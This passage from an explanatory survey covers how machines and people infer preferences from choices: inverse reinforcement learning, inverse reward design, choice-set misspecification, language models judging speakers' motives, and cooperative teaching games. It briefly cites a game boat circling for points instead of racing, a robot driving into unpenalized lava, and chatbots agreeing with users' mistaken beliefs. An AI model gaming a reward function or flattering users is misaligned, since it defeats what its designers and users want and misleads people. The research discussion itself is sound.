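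Whether the principal gains by setting a minimum depends on how strongly agents object to it. Suppose that without a minimum, half of all agents would give nothing and the other half would give 30 points, for an average of 15. A minimum of 10 raises the first group to 10. If the second group takes offence and gives only 15, the average falls to 12.5 and the principal is worse off. If the second group takes offence but still gives 22, the average rises to 16 and the principal is better off.

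Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the low-minimum and medium-minimum conditions four times, with 476 participants in total. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but unlike in the original study, these costs were usually too small to cancel the benefit of forcing more out of the least willing agents. The finding that control signals distrust therefore looks fairly reliable, but the claim that control backfires overall does not.

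An agent could also misread a minimum as a sign of distrust when the principal routinely sets one for every agent. As with the commission on B, a restriction is informative only to the extent that the principal would have treated a trusted agent differently.

### Menus built to steer someone

Presenters can also steer people by adding options. In *Why Do People Suggest What They Do Not Want?* (2003), Rebecca Hamilton studied people who put together options for someone else while hoping for a particular choice. They sometimes suggested things they didn't want themselves, because these would make their favourite look better through the attraction or compromise effect. Ordinary people evidently have some idea of how a menu affects the person reading it.

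Suppose a friend wants to eat at an expensive Italian restaurant and suggests three places: the Italian, a cheap noodle bar, and a French restaurant that costs as much as the Italian and has worse food. The French restaurant is a decoy. If a helpful friend would include such a place 5% of the time and a scheming one 50% of the time, and the two kinds of friend were equally likely beforehand, seeing it raises the probability that the friend is scheming to 91%. This assumes the friend knows the French restaurant's food is worse. An uninformed friend might suggest it in good faith, so the chooser again has to judge the friend's knowledge and motives together.

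A chooser who recognizes the friend's motive may still be influenced by the decoy. If the decoy works because the chooser takes it as a hint that good cooking should matter tonight, it stops working once the friend's motive is clear. But if the Italian restaurant looks better next to the French one, according to theories of direct comparison, the chooser can distrust the friend and still be drawn to the Italian restaurant. To avoid this, the chooser would have to ignore the French restaurant and compare only the other two.

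Presenters also misjudge how people will evaluate a menu, as in the presenter's paradox. If two items are worth 9 and 3 out of 10, a presenter who adds the scores gets 12 and includes both items. An evaluator who averages them gets 6 and would have preferred the first item alone.

Weaver, Stephen Garcia and Norbert Schwarz found this with a music player, among other things. Evaluators were willing to pay less for a player with a cover and one free song than for the same player with only the cover. Yet most people in the seller's role chose to offer the package with the song. If the evaluators had merely been unimpressed by the song, they could have ignored it and offered the same price for both packages.

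Averaging is one explanation, but the evaluators may also have been reasoning about the seller. In Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn's (2013) model of faint praise, when a referee says only that James has very good handwriting, the reader concludes that the referee had nothing better to say. That conclusion depends on the referee knowing James well. A single free song might similarly suggest that the seller had nothing more valuable to offer. If the evaluators reasoned this way, they were wrong about how sellers choose, because most sellers in the experiment would have added the song to an already good package.

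## Machines that learn preferences from human selections

The people who offered less for the music player with a free song may have misjudged how the seller put the package together. A machine that learns what people want by observing them can go wrong in the same way, because it also relies on an assumption about how they make their choices.

A machine that learns preferences from human selections usually infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what a person or system is trying to achieve. Engineers can also write one by hand, but they often leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that circled on the spot collecting points instead of finishing the race. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms that work out a reward function from someone's behaviour, an approach called inverse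 reinforcement learning. Researchers at first used demonstrations of a task as evidence, and later added other kinds, such as comparisons, pushes and use of the off switch.

### Feedback as a pick from a set

Each kind of evidence originally had its own method. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers most of them:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ξ) | c]) / Σ_c′ exp(β × E[r(ξ) | c′])

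Here c is what the person did, and C is the set of options the person had, including c. The reward function is r, and ξ is a trajectory, the whole course of the robot's behaviour. E[r(ξ) | c] is the average reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the softmax choice rule with reward in place of utility. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for different reward functions.

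To apply the formula, an engineer has to specify the option set and a "grounding function", which translates each option into robot behaviour. A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't score a push or a sentence directly.

| Feedback | Option set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on display | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have shown | The route itself |
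| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned route, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any route that obeys the instruction |

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug. Keeping off the rug and reaching the far door are each worth either 0 or 2 to the owner, and all four combinations are equally likely. The consistency parameter β is 1. The owner compares two routes that both reach the door and picks the one that goes round the rug. The probability that the owner cares about the rug rises from 50% to 64%, but the probability that the owner cares about reaching the door stays at 50%, because both routes reach it.

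Now suppose the owner demonstrates the same route but could have shown any of four, which go either round the rug or across it and either reach the door or stop short. Both probabilities rise to 64%. Although the route is the same, the larger set of options makes it evidence about the door as well.

In a correction, the robot starts across the rug and the owner pushes it to one side. The owner could have pushed harder, more gently or in another direction, so this option set is also large. But Jeon and colleagues' grounding function keeps both ends of the route fixed, so the route ends at the door whichever push the owner chooses. The robot can therefore learn from the correction how the owner feels about it crossing the rug, but not whether the owner wants it to go to the door.

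A demonstration is informative because the person has, in effect, chosen it from far more routes than anyone could list. But nobody observes the full set of routes, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong set and so infer a worse reward function. A comparison avoids this risk because the robot knows both options. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most useful feedback at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

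Comparisons have since become a standard way to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer, and engineers fit a reward function to these picks and train the chatbot to score highly on it. A pick shows only which answer the rater preferred, so a rater who thinks both are bad can't show this by choosing.

### Three readings of a salad

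The formula takes the option set as given, wherever it came from. Suppose a household robot sees a guest eat a salad and has to infer whether the guest prefers salad or steak. The preferred dish has a utility of 2 and the other 0, the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, and β is again 1.

If steak was also available, a salad-lover would take the salad with probability 0.88 and a steak-lover with probability 0.12, so the robot should raise its estimate of the probability that the guest prefers salad from 0.50 to 0.88. If salad was the only dish, the guest would have eaten it whatever their preference, so the estimate should stay at 0.50.

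But suppose the host planned the meal knowing the guest well, and leaves steak out with probability 0.8 for a salad-lover and 0.2 for a steak-lover. The menu alone should then raise the belief that the guest is a salad-lover to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80, before the guest chooses anything.

| What the robot assumes | Belief that the guest prefers salad |
|---|---|
| Steak was available, and nobody chose the menu with the guest in mind | 0.88 |
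| Salad was the only dish, and nobody chose the menu with the guest in mind | 0.50 |
| A host who knows the guest left steak out | 0.80 |

Standard methods use the first reading, and would give the second if the engineer specified a set of one dish. They leave out the third because the formula has no term for a presenter.

The presenter also matters when the guest has a real choice. If the same host serves both dishes, that suggests the guest likes steak, and the probability that the guest prefers salad falls to 0.20. If the guest then takes the salad, the probability rises only to 0.65. A robot that considers the pick alone would put it at 0.88.

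Jeon and colleagues come closest to this reasoning with an idea they call meta-choice. Someone who switches off a robot when they could have corrected it has chosen between two kinds of feedback, each with its own option set, and the robot can learn from that choice too. However, the same person selects the set and picks from it, so meta-choice doesn't cover the host.

Ignoring who chose which options to offer is often correct. When a rater compares two chatbot answers, for example, software has usually generated both without any information about the rater's tastes, so the pair offered is no evidence of those tastes. The omission matters more when a machine learns from records of ordinary life, where shopkeepers, relatives and employers choose many of the options with particular people in mind.

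### The written reward function as a selection

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand is also making a selection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and should consider the situations the engineer had in mind when writing it.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those and tests it on maps that contain nothing else. The robot then encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalize, so a robot that follows the function literally will drive straight in.

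Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably wrote a function that works well on her own maps:

P(written reward | true reward, training maps) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward on the training maps)

The expected true reward is what a robot following the written function would earn on those maps, as judged by what Alice really wants. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the function she meant from the one she wrote. Since her maps contained no lava, the written function would have worked equally well whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't mind. The robot's probabilities for these three possibilities therefore don't change.

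A learner should conclude the opposite when a teacher leaves out an example. The teacher who showed object a had considered b and decided against it, so the learner could infer something from b's absence. The robot can't infer anything about Alice's wishes from the absence of lava in her function, because she never considered lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret a statement by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

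A robot that is unsure about lava may still cross it. Suppose crossing one square of lava saves time worth 3 to Alice, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward function it still considers plausible. The shortcut is then worth 3 − 10 = −7, so the robot goes round.

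They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written function literally. This held even when neither robot had a lava detector and each square appeared only as 50 noisy sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the written function relied on software that labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as the target.

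A second test imitated the racing boat's behaviour. Two sensors gave matching readings throughout the training maps, but on the test maps one of them registered lava as the target. Alice's function could have relied on either sensor without changing how the robot behaved in training. The cautious robot therefore headed for the target that both sensors detected.

The tests compared a robot that makes the inference and plans cautiously with one that does neither, so they don't show how much the inference contributed. A robot with a simple rule against entering unfamiliar terrain might have avoided the lava too. It would also have avoided an unexpected pot of gold, a fault that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their own robot. The researchers chose the written reward functions themselves or drew them at random, so the tests don't show how human designers go wrong. The model also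 treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real designers may consistently overlook the same things.

A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lists what the method must know in advance, including the full range of reward functions the designer could have written, which is another option set that nobody observes.

### When the machine assumes the wrong options

Choice-set misspecification is an observer's error about which options the chooser had or considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shopper hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

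More evidence of the same kind makes the error worse. Suppose the guest from the earlier example eats lunch every day in a canteen that serves only salad, but the robot assumes that steak is also available. Each lunch multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers salad" by 7.39. After three lunches, the robot assigns that preference a probability of 99.8%, when it should still assign 50%.

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by two criteria. The first is whether the person had access to the best option in the real and assumed sets combined. The codes below begin with A if they did and B if they didn't. The second is how the assumed set differs from the real one. It may leave out real options (1), include options the person didn't have (2), or do both (3). There is no B1, because if the assumed set contains only real options, the person had access to every option in both sets.

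The analysis leaves out cases where the person picks something that the robot's assumption rules out. The robot can then detect that the assumption is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

The experiment included 24 simulated trials for each type of error, in which a person showed a robot a route through a grid with lava in it. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

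| Error | Assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Wrong in both directions | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| B3 | Wrong in both directions | No | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7.

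The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images because the robot's two possible mistakes are the reverse of each other. It can assume set X when the real set is Y, or Y when the real set is X. If the person would pick the same option from either set, the two mistakes produce regret of the same size and opposite sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore exactly zero when both mistakes are equally common, though the robot may still lose a lot in a single case.

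In the salad-only canteen, a robot's mistaken assumption that steak was available can help or harm its learning, depending on what the guest prefers. If the guest prefers salad, the best option was available and the error is A2. After one lunch, the robot's belief in the truth rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The robot is too confident here, so the last column of the table describes only a tendency. If the guest prefers steak, the error is B2, and the robot's belief in the truth falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

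B3 can be worse because the person's pick may be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a guest likes salad best, then steak, then fish, then pie. The canteen has only fish and pie, so the guest takes the fish. A robot that thinks the menu was salad, steak and fish will conclude that the guest likes fish best, though fish is the guest's least favourite of the three. If the robot's set had also included the pie, the error would be B2. The robot would still overrate the fish but would learn that the guest prefers it to pie.

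Freedman and colleagues suggest that engineers should err towards assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. This seems reasonable as protection against the worst errors, but the apparent benefit of A2 is weak support for it, because an average regret of −0.04 over 24 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.49, is indistinguishable from zero. A larger set also makes B2 more likely, and the peanut example is a case of B2.

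In another of their simulations, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's set had one extra route, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, which led it to badly wrong conclusions, with a regret of 0.67. This was the only simulation with a realistic human bias. In the others, the researchers picked the option sets at random, so the averages don't show how often each error would occur in practice.

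### Why hard decisions reveal more

Even an observer who knows all the options may learn little from an easy decision. If a traveller has a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, no official will order a quarantine, however they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision will depend on how the official weighs them.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, make this precise for decisions between two actions. They use inverse decision theory, a framework for inferring how seriously someone takes one kind of mistake compared with another. Kalatu Davies and Richard Swartz's group introduced it about fifteen years earlier to study doctors' treatment decisions.

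Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, and q is the probability that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient results in a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one results in a loss of 1 − c. The average loss is c × (1 − q) from treating and (1 − c) × q from not treating, so treating is better whenever q is greater than c. An observer can therefore infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

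A doctor with c at 0.1 and another with c at 0.3 will agree about every patient whose risk is 0% or 100%. They disagree about a patient with a 20% risk, so only patients like that one can tell an observer which doctor is which. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can be at least 1 − δ sure of estimating c to within ε after m decisions, where

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

and p measures how common patients with risks close to c are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of estimating c to within 0.05. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. If every case is clear, p is zero and no number of decisions will do.

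The result also holds for some imperfect choosers. A doctor in a busy emergency room might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the number of decisions needed follows the same formula. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the observer can still identify c under some further conditions, but halving the margin of error can require about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

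An observer could test for unequal treatment by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. If the estimates differ, the doctor is applying a different standard to each group, even if the groups also differ in how ill they are.

All of this assumes that the observer can calculate q and that the doctor judges it correctly from the information they use. Suppose a doctor's c is 0.2 but they overestimate every risk by a factor of two. They will start treating at a true risk of 10%, so the observer will conclude that c is 0.1. This is the old problem of separating what someone wants from what they believe, and uncertain decisions help only if the observer already knows what the person believes. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known in practice, and that people may not minimise their expected losses as the theory requires.

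### Language models as readers of choices

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are not given a formula for how people choose, but they may have absorbed one from their training text. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems, each already answered by at least 15 people. People often don't pick the gamble with the higher expected value. For example, many would take a certain $50 over a 55% chance of $100. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher expected value and 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its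 answers were closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models the 47 choices of candy or electric shocks that Jern, Lucas and Kemp had used with students. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, so the researchers had every model compare the choices two at a time and built a ranking from the results. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' for candy and 0.87 for shocks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

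GPT-4o thus predicted well what other readers would infer from a choice, but was much worse at predicting what choosers do. Liu and colleagues argue that people, too, expect others to be more rational than they really are. The candy task provides only limited support for this, because the model that best fit the students' judgments was a softmax rule, which assumes that people make mistakes. The people in that task were also invented, so a high score shows agreement with the students, not accuracy about anybody's real tastes.

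The models may have seen the original candy study in training. Liu and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, because they changed the wording, shuffled the items and replaced the single ranking with pairwise comparisons. These changes would make the published order hard to recall, but a model could still recognize the principle behind it.

Newer models may choose more like people, at least in some tasks. Bini and Jin (2026) ran a large set of classic economics and psychology experiments on several families of models. More advanced and larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own answers, and a model could answer like a person but still predict that other people will be more rational than they are. *Can Large Language Models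 Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, by Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, tests more directly whether recent models can predict players' moves in two games and use what earlier rounds reveal about motives such as greed and aversion to risk.

### Language models and the motives of speakers

A language model that shops or searches for someone also has to consider the motives of those presenting the options, many of whom are selling something. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take such motives into account.

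In the first of three experiments, one player estimated the difference between two numbers of dots, and a second player had a harder version with the same answer. The second player then either received the first player's advice or secretly saw the first player's answer. A competitor has a reason to give bad advice but not to write down a wrong answer in private. In the role of the second player, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards answers they secretly saw than towards advice, as people do. Step-by-step reasoning made them move further in both cases, and much further than people did.

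The second experiment varied how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the speaker stood to gain. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a formula by Kerem Oktar and others, in which a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The speaker's benevolence, λ, ranges from 0, where they care only about their own gain, to 1, where they care only about the listener. The listener works out how likely a speaker with a given λ would be to recommend a good product and a bad one, then applies Bayes' rule.

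Suppose a product is equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the listener) or bad (worth −1). The speaker either recommends it, in which case the listener buys it, or says nothing, which is worth 0 to both. Speakers follow the softmax rule with a consistency parameter of 1, and λ is 0.5. If the speaker earns nothing from the sale, a recommendation raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 62%. With a commission worth 2 to the speaker, the probability rises only to 57%. With a commission worth 10, it barely changes, because the speaker would almost always recommend the product, even if it were bad.

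The recommendations in the experiment concerned finance, property and medicine. The judgements of models that answer without reasoning at length correlated above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the formula. Models built to reason at length were worse at judging motives, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87 with people and between 0.32 and 0.72 with the formula.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked the models to judge sponsors' products from 300 sponsored messages in YouTube videos. The correlation with the formula fell below 0.2, partly because the models attended less to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives when a transcript was full of other details. A prompt that highlighted intentions and incentives brought their judgements considerably closer to the formula. The low correlation shows that the models were inconsistent about motives. It doesn't show how often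 they were wrong about quality, because the researchers compared their judgements with a formula and not with tests of the products.

Wu and colleagues suggest that too little attention to motives may also explain some common chatbot faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which evaluates how models reason about teachers' intentions, offers a similar interpretation. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines the problem in agentic tasks, where a model acts on someone's behalf and wrongly trusting a message can lead to a bad action as well as a bad answer.

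Some recent models may also view people too favorably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares how Google's Gemma 4 12B, four Claude models and human participants rated four possible motives. Of the participants, 125 were given a first-hand version of the scenario and 742 a second-hand version. The title states the main finding. The study did not measure trust in recommendations, but how models rate motives could affect it, because a recommendation is stronger evidence to someone who expects its source to be helpful.

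## Demonstrations and questions chosen to inform the other side

People often do a task differently when they know a learner is watching, but machines that learn from demonstrations are usually designed to assume that the person was just doing the task as well as they could. A cook who normally washes their hands quickly after touching raw chicken may do it slowly when teaching a beginner, and check that the beginner is looking, because the beginner has to learn that raw chicken mustn't touch other food.

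Like a teacher who picks examples, this cook chooses actions to inform an observer. If the cook also wants dinner, the same actions have to both inform the observer and produce a meal.

### Doing and showing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled the difference by applying the teacher's equation to whole demonstrations:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R | j′)^α

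j is the demonstrator's path and R is the true reward function. P_observing(R | j) is the probability an observer would assign to R after seeing the path, if the observer assumed the demonstrator was only doing the task. The sum runs over every path j′ the demonstrator could have taken, and α is the consistency parameter, as before.

Ho and colleagues first tested the model with 59 online participants on a grid with three possible goals. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Going right before going up to the first goal looks for a while like heading for the corner, while going up first makes the destination clear early. Participants who only had to reach the goal took the clearer kind of path in an average of 1.05 of three trials, compared with 1.82 for those who had to show a partner where the goal was. Any path that ends at the goal eventually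 reveals it, so participants who were showing a partner made the goal clearer than they needed to.

In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own paths. The other group also earned points for how well a partner who had watched them would do on a different grid.

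If orange and cyan are both safe, someone who is only doing the task may cross the orange tiles and never touch a cyan one, so an observer learns little about cyan. People showing the task visited more of the safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. They also walked in loops, returning an average of 1.38 times to a tile they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. Their detours didn't significantly reduce the points they earned.

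A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths, even though it treats every demonstrator as simply doing the task. So human teaching can help an algorithm that isn't designed to detect it.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) seem to have reanalysed the same tile data in *Communication in Action*, since the task and number of participants match and they describe the 2016 paper as a preliminary version. Their model separates a demonstrator's practical goal from the goal of changing what an observer believes. For example, a father tying his daughter's shoes may want them tied and also want her to learn how. Adding the goal of changing beliefs greatly improved the model's fit to the paths of people demonstrating the task, but did not significantly improve it for people only doing the task.

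In the 2020 paper, human observers also watched a demonstration and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of judging correctly were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task rather than just doing it. For example, an observer who was right 75% of the time after watching someone do the task would be right 82% of the time after watching someone show it. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would raise 75% to 77%. The demonstrator's choice of path therefore helped observers much more than knowing the reason for it.

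### A game in which only the human knows the goal

If people adapt their behaviour to what a machine will learn from it, a designer can treat the two as players in one game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game. At each step, a human and a robot see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions.

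In the game, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee. A robot that instead adopted the reward function it inferred from someone's mornings might try to get coffee for itself. The human also has a reason to do more than make coffee efficiently, such as showing the robot where to find more coffee, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ could be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

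Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 more staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. But if she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. That is 4.1 more on the robot's turn, for a loss of 0.02 on her own.

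For any θ, making two staples gives a total reward of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example proves that doing the task perfectly can be a poor way to teach even a robot that expects a perfect performance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of perfect performance.

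They also simulated both kinds of human on a grid with areas of high and low reward. In one illustration, a human who ignored the robot went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A human who took the robot's learning into account visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the second kind of demonstration. However, the simulated humans knew how the robot learned, and the best solution to the game requires the two players to coordinate their strategies perfectly in advance, which real users and robots can't normally do.

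### Soup or salad

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with one who follows the softmax rule:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here a is the human's action, s is the state of the world, b is the robot's current belief about the goal, and θ is the true goal. Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the human takes action a. The full version also includes the robot's action, which the human sees before choosing. Because Q depends on the robot's belief, an action that corrects a false belief can be worth taking even if it achieves nothing else.

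The robot uses the same expression for the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the two strategies depend on each other, as a teacher's and a learner's do. Fisac and colleagues call the robot "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words.

In their kitchen example, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added it. A literal robot sees exactly the same actions but assumes that she acts as though it already knew her goal, and it fails to work out what she wants.

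Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four possible recipes:

| How reliably the human picks the best action | Human ignores the robot's learning, robot is literal | Human takes it into account, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly well (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Well (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

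No people took part, so these figures show how much the pair could gain if the human behaved exactly as the robot's model predicts. Both players also change between the columns, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of teaching from the benefit of interpreting it correctly.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games by using the fact that the human already knows the reward function. This let them solve larger problems, in which the strategy computed for the human still involved teaching and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

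### Learning rules from people's examples

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) reports a test of a pragmatic learner on examples that people had written. Online workers were asked to help teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in s". Most of them had never used regular expressions, the notation programmers use for such rules. They could write as many strings as they liked, labelling each as fitting the rule or not. The analysis included 39 people.

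Many people wrote a string that fit the rule and then changed it slightly so that it no longer did, such as 12345 followed by 1234. Pairs like these show the learner where a rule stops applying. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of characters, each person's set contained 3.27 groups on average, fewer than the five or so expected by chance. However, people mislabelled 6.6% of their examples.

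The researchers gave the example strings to two computer learners, each of which had to identify the right rule from three candidates. When the right rule was "exactly five digits", the other candidates were "any five characters" and "any number of digits". The literal learner assumed weak sampling, while the pragmatic learner assumed that a teacher had chosen the strings to inform the literal learner.

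The string 12345 fits all three. The counterexample 1234 rules out "any number of digits", and 1234A rules out "any five characters". A pragmatic learner can also use what the teacher left out, because a teacher who meant "any number of digits" would have had good reason to include a longer or shorter number as a positive example.

The pragmatic learner generally did better than the literal learner and never did worse. In some cases it raised the probability of the right rule from 25% to 80%. The two were about equal when α was 1, so the benefit depended on assuming that teachers strongly prefer helpful examples.

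This was an easier test than most machines would face. Ouyang and Frank chose the three candidates for each rule by hand, and their teacher model selected only from sets of examples that people had written. They had also asked those people to teach, so the pragmatic learner's assumption that the examples came from a teacher was correct.

### Which wrong assumption costs more?

A robot in someone's home may not know whether a person is teaching it or just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal human for a teacher or a teacher for a literal human.

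In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to learn whether it may cross the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass isn't allowed, the person uses the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use either, but a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed.

Suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first and the robot sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot gives "grass isn't allowed" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. A pragmatic robot is certain of it, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on the grass. If grass is allowed and the person was a literal human who happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false.

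To compare the four pairings, suppose the robot receives a penalty equal to the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer. The average penalties are as follows:

| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. With a teaching human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that human. With a literal robot, the teaching human does at least as well as the literal human, because she chooses her behaviour to help that robot. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

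The proof shows which of the two mistakes is worse, but a designer also needs to know how often people teach. In the grass example, a pragmatic robot has a lower average penalty than a literal one only if more than 60% of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly, but not significantly, better than the pragmatic one with people who were showing the task. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where the humans followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem must be how real people differ from the model.

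People depart from the teaching model partly because they don't always teach when they try to. The literal model better described 90% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70% of those demonstrating it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. In Ham and colleagues' study of bead necklaces, people similarly arranged their patterns from left to right in a way the teaching model didn't capture.

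A model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's paths much better, but a robot that used it identified the reward function no more accurately. This may be partly because a model can predict many details of behaviour that are unrelated to the goal. For example, it might accurately predict how often people double back, yet lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about the tiles when they do.

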